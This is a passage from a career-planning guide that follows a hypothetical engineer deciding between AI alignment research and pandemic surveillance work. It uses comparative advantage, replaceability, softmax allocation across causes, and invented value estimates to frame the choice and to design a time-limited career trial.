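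The comparison group will also have changed by the time she finishes training. 80,000 Hours suggests favouring skills that are rare in the general population, since a growing community tends to become more like that population. The rarity of a person's background can matter more than its strength. For example, Greg Lewis, whose defence of deference Mara has already seen, had qualified as a doctor, which was uncommon among researchers in effective altruism, and he concluded that his comparative advantage was probably in research on biological risks. Mara's background is less unusual. Todd's impression in 2018 was that the community already had plenty of software engineers.

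The other mistake is to ignore demand. *Comparative advantage does not mean doing the thing you're best at* (West, 2022) describes job candidates at the Centre for Effective Altruism, a nonprofit, who said they ought to stay with their current employer because they were the best in the world at optimising its obscure database. But an organisation that does a lot of good may need a mediocre graphic designer more than anyone needs someone superb at optimising that database. Mara would make the same mistake if she chose surveillance only because her fit there is 1.5.

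West thinks that cases like Noor and Ilan's are rare and that the theory misleads people more often than it helps. West advises people to apply and let the hiring manager decide, because the manager knows who else has applied. One software engineer replied that he'd had little luck with engineering jobs in effective altruism but kept winning small prizes for writing, and wondered whether this meant he was better suited to writing.

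This is good advice for most applicants, but a manager who hires the best candidate can still get the wrong result. Suppose Noor would do 11 units in alignment instead of 8. The alignment employer would now prefer her to Ilan, and together they would do 14 units when they could have done 16. 80,000 Hours says some managers try not to hire people who could do far more good elsewhere. They can only do this if they know about the other job, so Mara should mention her surveillance offer.

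### What happens to the post if she declines it

A surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations hasn't necessarily saved 100 extra people, because another surgeon would probably have taken the post. 80,000 Hours used to emphasise this idea, called replaceability, but moved away from it in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015). One reason was that employers often can't find another suitable person for a skilled job, so the post stays empty.

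The best applicant for a post may be much better than the runner-up, even when hundreds of people apply. 80,000 Hours' *How replaceable are the top candidates in large hiring rounds?* (2019) tested this by simulating applicants in a spreadsheet. When ability followed a bell curve, the gap between the best two shrank to about 0.3 standard deviations as the number of applicants grew. When a few people were far better than everyone else, the gap grew with the number of applicants, because a larger pool is more likely to include one extraordinary person, even though it also has more good runners-up.

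80,000 Hours didn't know which version of the simulation was closer to real jobs, and some evidence pointed to a bell curve even for doctors. The real gap may also be smaller than the simulated one, because badly underqualified and overqualified people seldom apply and employers misjudge applicants.

The number of posts also matters. In the more unequal version, the gap between the tenth and eleventh applicants was a twentieth of the gap between the top two. In a programme as large as MATS, the last person to get an offer is probably very similar to the first person to miss out. If Mara only just gets in, she adds little that the next applicant wouldn't have. She may add far more to a team that has one post and nobody else it wants to hire.

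A large pool also makes it harder to come first. On a bell curve, someone two standard deviations above average has about an 81% chance of beating nine random rivals, but only a 10% chance of beating 99. 80,000 Hours still encourages people to apply, since the benefit of a good job usually far outweighs the effort of applying, and selection involves a lot of luck.

Thinking about replaceability can also mislead people who forget that the runner-up could do other work. Suppose Ilan knows that Noor will take the alignment post if he declines it. He would do 10 units of good there and she would do 8, so he seems to add only 2. Surveillance looks better because he would add 3 units in a post he assumes would otherwise stay empty. But if he takes the alignment post, Noor can do 6 units of good in surveillance. Their combined total is then 16 units, compared with 11 if he takes surveillance and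 she takes alignment.

### When everyone follows the same ranking

Kulveit and Leech (2022) apply similar reasoning to the whole of effective altruism in *We can do better than argmax*. Argmax is the mathematical term for choosing the highest-scoring option. They say people in the movement often talk as if everyone should choose a cause this way, and that many simply take 80,000 Hours' top choice, AI, and adjust it slightly for personal fit.

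The rule works well for one extra researcher or donor when the estimates are reliable. It fails when hundreds of people follow it without coordinating:

1. Everyone sees that the next person would do the most good in the top cause.
2. They all move into it before anyone can see how many others are doing the same.
3. Mentors and operations staff can't keep up, so the later arrivals add less than they would have in the second-ranked cause.

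If nobody tries the lower-ranked causes, the group may also never discover that its ranking was wrong. When two causes rank almost equally, minor news can make people switch back and forth between them. Kulveit and Leech have seen people lose years to this switching.

Their alternative is for the community to spread its people using a function called softmax. If v is the estimated value of an option and T is a number called the temperature, then

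share of an option = e^(v/T) / (the sum of e^(v/T) over all options)

Suppose three causes have values of 5, 4 and 3. At a temperature of 1, the community would send 67% of its people to the best cause, 24% to the second and 9% to the third. At a temperature of 5, the shares would be 40%, 33% and 27%. At a temperature near zero, almost everyone would go to the best cause, as with argmax. Kulveit and Leech suggest starting at a high temperature, when the community knows little, and lowering it as people learn more. So some people should work on the second and third causes even if everybody agrees on the ranking.

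### Objections to spreading people out

Several commenters doubted that softmax has a principled justification. The result depends on the units, for example. If the community scored the same three causes 50, 40 and 30 and left the temperature at 1, more than 99.99% of its people would go to the first. It could raise the temperature to 10, but it would need a separate reason to choose that number. Kulveit and Leech replied that the formula has a short derivation from entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of choices is, though they hadn't included it. Another commenter said that an opponent can easily exploit someone who always picks whatever has done best so far, and that smoothing the choice solves this. That is a good argument for a program that makes thousands of choices and sees the results, but Mara will make very few career choices and may wait years to learn how each turned out.

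Another objection is that a careful maximiser already accounts for crowding. If the top cause is full, the next person's best choice is a different cause, so the maximiser needs no new rule. Commenters on the LessWrong copy of *We can do better than argmax* similarly argued that declining returns are enough to explain why people should spread out. One added that spreading out can also be a mistake, because two half-sized projects may both fail where one full-sized project would have worked.

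Kulveit and Leech accept that a perfect maximiser would get all of this right. They reply that people can't do the calculation and instead copy the answers of a few organisations that did it without knowing anyone's circumstances. This is a fair description of Mara's friends, whose opinions overlap heavily. But it doesn't follow that people would do better with softmax than by adjusting those answers for crowding as well as they can.

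Eric Neyman defends a simpler rule for donors, which is that each should split their money in the way that would be best if all like-minded donors did the same. Suppose 1,000 people have $1,000 each, and everyone agrees that charity A is the better place for the next dollar. But A can use only $700,000 well, and the other $300,000 would do more good at charity B. If every donor picks A, it gets $300,000 more than it can use well. Under Neyman's rule, each donor gives $700 to A and $300 to B. Mara can't spend 70% of her career on alignment and 30% on surveillance at once, but a group can use comparative advantage to decide which 30% of its members should work on surveillance.

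She can do this without thinking of the group as a person with a plan. In *Doing good together*, Greaves accepts that some of the best ways to do good need deliberate coordination, but argues that we can understand them by looking only at individuals and their choices.

One commenter argued that people often exaggerate diminishing returns. If the next person could do ten times as much good in AI safety as in pandemic work, AI safety would have to grow roughly tenfold relative to pandemic work before the two were equal. If the problem is a temporary shortage of mentors, people can build skills until it passes. The commenter still wanted to spread people out, with roughly 50% on the top one to three problems, 20% on the next couple, 20% exploring problems that might turn out to be the most important, and 10% on other popular ones. This was mainly because personal fit can change how much good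 someone does by a factor of ten or more.

Another commenter agreed with the theory but worried that readers would conclude that fewer people should go into alignment. This commenter thought that too few people, especially among the most able, were choosing AI because they underestimated the risk, found the work intimidating or disliked the culture around it. Someone replied that too few people in the world were working on alignment, but too large a share of effective altruists were. Another person thought that other areas were barely making progress because their best people kept leaving for alignment, but nobody offered data for any of these claims.

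### What these arguments mean for one person in 2026

If Kulveit and Leech are right, Mara can take the surveillance job and still believe that AI is the more important problem. She doesn't have to justify her choice by persuading herself that AI is decades away. But their argument is about how many people should work on each problem, so it doesn't show that Mara should be one of the people working on pandemics. To decide that, she has to look at her comparative advantage.

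If the careful maximisers are right, Mara should include crowding in her own estimate. In the logarithmic model from her check on marginal value, a person with typical fit in both jobs should prefer alignment until the field has grown to 2.3 times its present size, if pandemic surveillance doesn't grow. For Mara, growth of 8% would make the two jobs equal. So the commenter who thought crowding was exaggerated could be right about most of the people her friends advise, even though Mara has good reason to worry about it.

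The claim that too few able people go into AI is harder to apply. The commenters made it in 2022, before much of the field's recent growth, so it is probably weaker now for junior researchers than for founders and other people the field is short of. It would also give Mara a reason to choose alignment only if she were unusually good at it, but her expected fit is 0.7.

If AI could automate most research by 2028, a community has less reason to explore other problems because it would have less time to use what it finds. But people's uncertainty about AI is a reason to explore more. Mara should at least avoid changing direction with every new forecast. Her two options are so close that almost any news could change which looks better, and she would lose months of training with each switch.

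### Estimating it without a central planner

Nobody has a list of every useful job and everyone who could do each one. Mara can still get some of that information from people making the same decisions.

She already plans to ask both hiring managers how good the next-best candidate is. She also needs to know what that person would do if they didn't get the post. 80,000 Hours suggests asking how large an annual donation the organisation would consider as good as hiring her. The answer will be rough, and an organisation with plenty of money may name a high figure for anyone. *Replaceability concerns and possible responses* recommends asking the manager how much difference one would make, and predicts that employers in effective altruism won't hold the question against an applicant. The surveillance employer may find that question strange, so she could instead ask how hard the post would be to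 fill.

Whichever post Mara takes, the runner-up for it will have to do something else. Suppose that would lose 2 units of good if she took the alignment post and 1 if she took the surveillance post (both figures are invented). The extra loss of 1 unit from taking the alignment post is larger than her lead of 0.36, so she should choose surveillance. After a good trial her lead would be 1.61, and she should choose alignment.

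She should also ask her friends what they would do if she took the surveillance job. If none of them would change their plans, she can treat those plans as fixed and choose the job where she adds most. But if one of them is considering the same two posts, they should compare their estimates, as Noor and Ilan could. Todd did this in the early days of 80,000 Hours, when he and his colleague Matt were each deciding whether to run the organisation or earn money to fund it. They thought Todd would be better at running it and Matt could earn more. So Todd became chief executive, although earning money might have been the better choice for him if Matt were left out of the comparison.

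Finally, Mara can ask each of the eight friends who else they have told to retrain this year. If one friend has steered six engineers towards the same fellowship, those engineers are some of her competitors, and one of them may want the surveillance job.

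## Making the choice and running it as a trial

Mara's answers don't all favour the same job. She thinks extra alignment work is probably very valuable, but she is a much better fit for pandemic surveillance, and other people may want the alignment post. She has to combine these answers, and people who give career advice disagree about how.

### Three rules for combining the answers

One rule is to start with the most important option and drop it only for a good reason. Trevor Levin (2022), in *(Even) More Early-Career EAs Should Try AI Safety Technical Research*, recommended this to effective altruists (EAs) early in their careers. He argued that careers differ enormously in how much good they do, and that people can't tell whether they'd be very good at something without trying it. He therefore suggested that they list the things they might be very good at, start with the one that would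 do the most good if they turned out to be very good at it, and work down the list. He put technical AI safety research at the top. He was about 70% confident that more than half of these people should try it for a few months, though he said they could quit if they were completely bored and miserable.

In May 2023 he added a note withdrawing that conclusion. Policy work now seemed more tractable to him than before, and alignment research less so. He thought most of these people should try to contribute to AI governance, unless they had exceptional talent for alignment research or were a very strong fit for something else. But he kept the rule of picking the most important option and ruling it out only if differences in fit outweigh differences in importance.

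The rule is therefore only as reliable as the ranking. Someone who followed the post in the summer of 2022 and retrained for a year would have finished just after Levin changed his mind. Within days of the post, a commenter who worked in AI policy guessed that only about 25 people were doing high-quality work in that field, compared with as many as 200 in technical research. The commenter doubted that someone who could do either should become the 200th researcher instead of the 25th policy specialist. Levin toned down parts of the post in response but kept its conclusion until the following year.

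Levin's rule also requires more evidence to leave the top option than to choose it. That is reasonable for a student, who has little evidence about any job, but Mara has five years of evidence that she is a good engineer. Levin makes exceptions for people who would give up a lot by trying research, or who have good reason to think they could be exceptional at another high-priority job, and Mara may be one of them.

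80,000 Hours gives more weight to fit. Its career guide says that someone with several promising options who can't tell which is best should usually pick the one that suits them best, and that it would never recommend a high-impact job that a person would be bad at. This rule helps keep people out of highly ranked work they can't do, but it can lead to a worse choice when the promising options differ a lot in importance. Even after a good trial project, Mara's expected fit would be 0.88 in alignment and 1.5 in surveillance, so by this rule she would take the surveillance job, although her value model estimates 6.11 units of good for alignment and 4.5 for surveillance. The rule also favours whatever someone already does, because they've had time to get good at it. 80,000 Hours tries to correct for this by telling people to ask "What could I become good at?"

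If Mara instead followed only her own impression, she would be relying on two weeks of reading and giving no weight to people who have thought about the question for years. Nanda values having one's own impression mainly for the motivation it gives. Suppose the arguments themselves left her only 40% convinced after those two weeks. Acting on that number alone, she would value alignment at 4.05 after a good trial and take the surveillance job.

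An impression can also come from something other than the arguments. Levin thinks high-achieving students choose careers mainly because of identity, emotion and status. He describes people who meet brilliant alignment researchers, decide they must be better suited to policy or philosophy, and find arguments for it afterwards. Someone whose friends all admire alignment researchers could end up in alignment in the same way.

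At 66% confidence in the importance claim, a typical person does 2.3 times as much good in alignment as in surveillance. So Mara should take the surveillance job only if her fit for it is more than 2.3 times her fit for alignment. Her fit for surveillance is now 2.1 times her fit for alignment. That ratio would fall to 1.7 after a good trial and rise to 2.9 after a bad one.

The same comparison shows when the simpler rules are good enough. If one option were a hundred times as important as the other, Mara's fit for it would have to be a hundred times worse before she rejected it, and Levin's rule would rarely mislead her. If the options were almost equally important, she could just choose the one that suited her better.

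### When to go against the peers

Mara can reject her friends' advice without thinking they are foolish, because she may know something they don't. Once five people who hire researchers have read her project, she has better evidence about her fit than friends who have never seen the project. She also knows more than they do about her savings and what the surveillance employer has offered her.

She can also decide against their advice if their reasons all come from one source, because she is then disagreeing with that source rather than with eight people. Their advice may be out of date, since anyone who read Levin's post in 2022 and never returned to it may still be recommending something he stopped recommending a year later.

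Or her friends may be giving advice for the average person. Mara needs to be much surer of the importance claim than someone with typical fit in both jobs, so advice that is right for most of the people they advise could still be wrong for her.

A good reason for departing from the advice is usually based on something that has happened. Levin went into policy because it interested him, he wrote and talked well, and he was a US citizen. He later decided that these reasons hadn't justified skipping research. Rapid promotion in a competitive policy job would have been much better evidence. He also thinks "I'm a people person" is a bad reason to avoid research, but finds it more convincing from someone who has worked on a long project and hated how little feedback they got.

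Mara should be suspicious of a doubt that appears just after a setback. If she decides that AI risk is exaggerated in the week after a programme rejects her, she should ask what she learned about AI that week. The rejection may be evidence about her fit, but it isn't evidence about how dangerous AI is. She should be just as careful about new enthusiasm for alignment that begins the day after a famous researcher praises her work. Writing the date next to each doubt will make the pattern easy to see.

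She should also be suspicious if no answer would change her mind. Suppose she imagines a good trial, a job offer and a convincing reply to every objection, and still doesn't want to go. Then something other than her doubts about AI is stopping her. That reason may be a good one, but she needs to know what it is.

### Mara's final comparison

If the trial project goes badly, alignment is worth 3.61 units and surveillance is worth 4.5, so Mara should take the surveillance job. If it goes well, alignment is worth 6.11, but only if she can start straight away.

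Suppose she needs six months of full-time retraining, and that both jobs will be useful for three years before AI changes everything. She would do alignment work for only two and a half of those years:

6.11 × 2.5/3 = 5.09

If the useful period is two years, six months is a quarter of it:

6.11 × 1.5/2 = 4.58

That is almost a tie with 4.5, and surveillance comes out ahead if the period is shorter than about 1.9 years. Retraining may also take longer than she hopes. *How to be an AI safety research engineer* tells readers to expect learning the skills and finding a job to take about a year. If that took up one of her three years, she would be left with 4.07. Todd told Qureshi that people without a background in AI can enter the field in a couple of months, but he was talking about jobs in operations, communications and policy.

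Assuming that AI will arrive on a fixed date overstates the loss from delaying a career, as Todd pointed out to Levin in 2022. Levin had estimated that starting a policy career a year later reduces the good someone does in their lifetime by 10–20%. He assumed that AI would arrive in about 20 years, when the person would be in their most senior and productive job. Todd replied that the date is uncertain, and that if AI came later, the person would have many more of those productive years. He assumed a 5% chance each year that AI would make all later work irrelevant, and calculated a loss of 6.6%. On that estimate, a year of exploring is worthwhile if it leads to a career at least 7% better. When Levin objected that the risk was probably lower in the near future, Todd tried 2% a year for the first decade and 7% after that, and the loss rose to 8%.

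Mara can make the same correction using the chances she already calculated for each forecast. On Kokotajlo's forecast, six months of retraining lowers her figure by 15%, to 5.18. On the Metaculus forecast, it lowers the figure by 6%, to 5.76.

So far she has assumed that she will find an alignment job. If she spends six months out of three years retraining, fails to find one and then goes into surveillance, she does 3.75 units of good. Taking the surveillance job now would do 4.5 units, so she would need a 56% chance of being hired in alignment for retraining to match it. If she had no job to go back to, she would need an 88% chance.

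The table compares her plans after a good trial, assuming three useful years. The numbers are invented, like the rest of the model.

| Plan | If she gets an alignment job | If she doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Apply now, without retraining | 6.11 | 4.5 |
| Take the surveillance job, train in the evenings and move after a year | 5.57 | 4.5 |
| Retrain full-time for six months | 5.09 | 3.75 |

Full-time retraining comes last because she does nothing useful while she retrains, even though it gets her into alignment six months earlier than evening study would. It would be the better plan only if it made her much more likely to get a job. For example, if it gave her an 80% chance and evening study gave her 20%, full-time retraining would lead 4.82 to 4.71.

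Displacing another candidate also matters more now, because the extra loss of 1 unit that Mara assumed earlier is larger than the 0.59 lead she has left after six months of retraining.

If the trial goes well, she should apply at once for contributor jobs that accept engineers without research experience. If one of those teams makes her an offer before the surveillance employer needs an answer, she should take it. Otherwise she should take the surveillance job and keep learning. She should accept that job only if she'd be content to stay, because most alignment applicants get rejected and her new employer will be relying on her. Her numbers don't support resigning to retrain with no job in sight, as several of her friends have in mind.

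### What the numbers leave out

Mara's units measure how much good she would do for the world. They leave out her savings, her family, her health, her right to live where she does, and whether she wants the life that comes with the job. She can agree that alignment research would do more good and still turn it down for one of these reasons. Some strict moral theories would require her to take the job with the highest number, whatever she had to give up. Few people live by such a theory in other parts of their lives, and she doesn't have to adopt one just because this decision is about AI.

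Money is the easiest of these to check. If Mara spends $3,500 a month (an invented figure), a year of retraining and job-hunting would cost her $42,000, not counting computing costs. A ten-week fellowship with a stipend would cover only part of that. If she has $15,000 in savings, she could reasonably decide against retraining for financial reasons alone.

A visa can matter even more. If her right to stay in the country depends on her employer, resigning to retrain might force her to leave. She'd also have trouble with a hiring process that includes several days of tests abroad. Someone with young children or a sick parent may be unable to move to London or San Francisco, where many of the jobs are. And some people don't want to spend their thirties in a small community that talks constantly about disaster.

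People may be tempted to hide reasons like these behind a belief about AI. Suppose Mara wants to live near her father, who has fallen ill, but she tells her friends that she has become sceptical about AI risk because that sounds more serious. They send her articles instead of helping her find remote work. Someone trying to work out how dangerous AI is counts her as another sceptic. After a year of defending the belief, she may hold it sincerely, and then she won't think to reconsider when her father recovers. If she says "I'm staying for my father", everybody has accurate information, and she'll know which change in her life should reopen the question.

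Mara can consider personal reasons even when the stakes are high, because the size of the problem doesn't change how much her own work would reduce it, and she can't do the work if she makes herself ill. People sometimes feel that the stakes rule out such reasons. In a comment on *The Alignment Community Is Culturally Broken* (2022), a LessWrong post about burnout, someone describes the combination of two thoughts as a trap. The first is that everything else is meaningless if the world ends, so a day off is a betrayal, and the second is that you aren't good enough to prevent it. A person who believes both can't let themselves stop, even though they don't think they can succeed.

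### What happened to people who tried

Much of what is known about such career changes comes from people who chose to talk about them. Thirteen people with an average of 15 years' experience, in fields including law, policy and technology, recently told interviewers that entering AI safety was the most complicated career change they had made. The interviewers' latest round covered 18 experienced professionals who had entered the field or were trying to. Seven had come to feel that they couldn't keep up the effort. At least three had left stable, well-paid jobs while they had families to support. One had gone through an eight-stage hiring process over eight months for a job managing a small team. Three had won a grant or a paid fellowship, and five had focused on their own projects.

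Most of the 18 people came to the interviewers through an earlier article about problems with hiring in the field, so people with bad experiences were probably more likely to take part. The interviewers didn't separate those who had found jobs from those still looking, so nobody can calculate a success rate from the results. Few of the 18 seem to have been aiming for research. Still, their cases show that long experience in another field doesn't guarantee a quick move into this one.

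*Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* (Marais, 2026) describes a similar struggle while it was still going on. Marais, a freelance web designer, spent six months treating paid work as a side project while she volunteered for two AI safety organisations, redesigning an events page for one and rebuilding the other's website. Two career advisers told her the field needed her skills. By June she had promising leads but no paid contract. She had also heard of organisations exploiting newcomers, who need to work for free to get noticed and feel they should make sacrifices for the cause.

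In the replies, a communications professional said that one of her mentors was leaving the field because of family obligations and the need for income. She wondered whether the field favored people who could afford a long period of uncertainty over those who could contribute most. Marais agreed, but asked whether this preference might be partly appropriate in a field that depends on a few donors.

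Other people got in quickly. *How I switched careers from software engineer to AI policy* is by an engineer who expected to need a few years and found a job three months after leaving the old one. *15 Unconventional Ways I Used My Generalist Background* is by a former school principal who reached a full-time role in AI safety in about a year. Success stories have the opposite bias to complaints, because few people publish a guide to a career change that failed. The engineer warns that the story may not apply to anyone else, and neither writer went into alignment research.

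*The Alignment Community Is Culturally Broken* objects to telling people that they are researchers of a certain quality and should leave if they fall below some threshold, because people can improve. A former aspiring researcher disagreed in a comment. He said he was below the threshold and wished he had given up earlier, and he thought that pushing too many people into AI safety would make more of them suffer as he had. He now had a relaxed, well-paid job in practical machine learning and was glad to have stopped. He also wanted career advice that served the reader's own interests, as ordinary guides to universities and jobs do, because AI safety guides also serve the movement's goals.

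One person who replied thought it was still better for people to try and fail than to be told not to try, as long as they failed fast and moved on. At a workshop in 2015, a senior member of the community had told him that he was probably not smart enough for alignment, although he had been studying maths and computer science for about two hours a day for almost seven months. Other senior people encouraged him, and he kept going. Two years later, the senior member who had discouraged him admitted the mistake.

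Another commenter distinguished people who are excited by the work from those who do it out of a vague sense of obligation. People who enjoy it may improve over several years, and even if they don't, they will have spent the time on something they liked. The commenter worried much more about people who had entered a career that didn't suit them out of dread. Someone else regretted that people treat training for AI safety as all or nothing, when those who don't become researchers can still teach newcomers or give feedback on other people's proposals.

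These comments are individual stories from 2022, and the post's writer didn't know whether burnout was more common in this community than elsewhere, but Mara can still learn from them. The man who stayed too long would have suffered less if he'd decided at the start when to stop. A fixed threshold of talent, applied after a few months, would have excluded the man who nearly left too soon. So she should set her own conditions for stopping, and base them on what happens over several months instead of one person's opinion of her ability.

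### Designing the trial

Whichever job Mara takes, she can treat it as a trial with an end date. 80,000 Hours' *How to make your career plan* recommends having a preferred plan, some nearby alternatives, and a temporary fallback that would pay the bills if everything went wrong. It also recommends reviewing the plan every 6 to 24 months. The table, whose details are invented, shows what Mara might write down before starting an alignment job. The last column is for someone who retrains full-time without an alignment job.

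| | Alignment job | Full-time retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 12 months | 6 months |
| Savings kept in reserve | 6 months of living costs | 3 months of living costs, on top of the cost of retraining |
| Way back | The surveillance employer agrees that she can reapply | Unpaid leave from the present job |
| Reviews | After 6 and 12 months | After 3 and 6 months |
| Stop at a review if | Her manager wouldn't hire her again, or she would choose surveillance if both jobs were open that day | 20 applications have produced no interviews |
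| Stop at once if | She has dreaded work or slept badly for a month, or the team asks her to hide results | The same health problems appear, or only the reserve is left |

A six-month trial is a compromise. One commenter on *The Alignment Community Is Culturally Broken* had heard from researchers that it's hard to judge someone's research in less than six months and that one or two years is more realistic. But if the useful period is only three years, a two-year trial would use up most of it. After six months, Mara's manager should at least know whether she catches errors and learns quickly, both of which matter a great deal for a contributor.

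She should arrange a way to return before she leaves, because it's much harder to negotiate one afterwards. 80,000 Hours gives the example of Bill Gates, who was already making sales when he left Harvard and had negotiated a year's leave, so he could have returned if the company had failed. The risks that deserve the most attention are those that could do permanent damage, such as burnout, depression, a ruined reputation or a broken commitment. A year on a lower salary would be unpleasant, but she could recover from it.

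The limit of 20 applications allows for bad luck. Suppose a strong candidate gets an interview from 15% of her applications. She would have a 9% chance of getting no interviews from 15 applications, and a 4% chance of getting none from 20. Real rejections aren't independent, so a run of failures is more likely than this. If employers point to a single gap in her CV that she can fill within a month, she might extend the trial once.

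Mara should also write down predictions, each with a probability. She might put 70% on her manager saying after six months that they would hire her again, and 60% on her still reading alignment papers for pleasure. *How to make career decisions and have impact* suggests choosing tests that could go either way. If she is 99% sure of a prediction, she'll probably learn nothing from it. Comparing the results with her probabilities will show whether she tends to be too hopeful about herself, which she'll need to know for her next plan.

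Someone else should keep a dated copy of what Mara wrote. 80,000 Hours' *The quick, medium, and long versions of career planning* suggests asking a friend to be an "accountability buddy" for a career review. Mara should choose someone who won't be disappointed by either result, which probably rules out all ten of the friends who gave her advice. At each review, this person reads out what she wrote before she says how she feels, because by then she may misremember what she expected. Mara still makes the decision. If she wants to change a stopping condition between reviews, she sends them her reason and waits two weeks, so that she doesn't change it because of a bad day.

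80,000 Hours thinks the most important question at the review is what she has learned since she made the plan. If she has learned little, she can carry on. It also suggests that she ask what she would choose if she were starting again that day, so that she doesn't count the months already spent as a reason to stay.

If she takes the surveillance job, she needs a date to review the choice, because without one she could easily stay for ten years without deciding to. She might reconsider after 12 months, or sooner if an alignment team offers her a job that needs no retraining.

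### Contributing from another job

Mara can do something about AI risk without working on it full-time. Todd told Qureshi that people can donate, correct misconceptions about AI among people they know, and build political support for a pause in AI development. He said METR had about 30 potentially valuable projects but enough staff for only one or two each quarter, so a donor might help it do more. By donating, Mara could also support work on AI risk while she worked on pandemics.

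Research is harder to do on the side. Commenters on *The Alignment Community Is Culturally Broken* disagreed about whether it's possible. One thought that people should worry less about which career they belong in, and that a small hobby might grow into something productive. Another replied that doing original research as a serious hobby takes about as much effort as changing careers, because the work has to be sustained. This commenter cited the alignment researcher John Wentworth, who thinks people go through about five years of bad ideas before they start having possibly good ones. If he is right, Mara shouldn't expect good original ideas from either evening work or six months of full-time retraining.

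Engineering is easier to divide into small pieces. Someone who replied to Marais proposed that AI safety organisations offer short contracts, so that both sides can see whether they suit each other without committing to a permanent job. Mara could offer to build one tool for searching AI incident logs, for a fixed price and by a set date. If a group can only take volunteers, she should agree on a limit, such as 40 hours, and ask for a written reference at the end.

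She should check her new contract first, since some employers restrict outside work or claim to own whatever their staff write. She should also set aside a fixed number of evenings a week, perhaps two, and note how many she uses. If she has skipped most of them by her 12-month review without being ill or unusually busy, she probably doesn't want to be a researcher as much as she thought.
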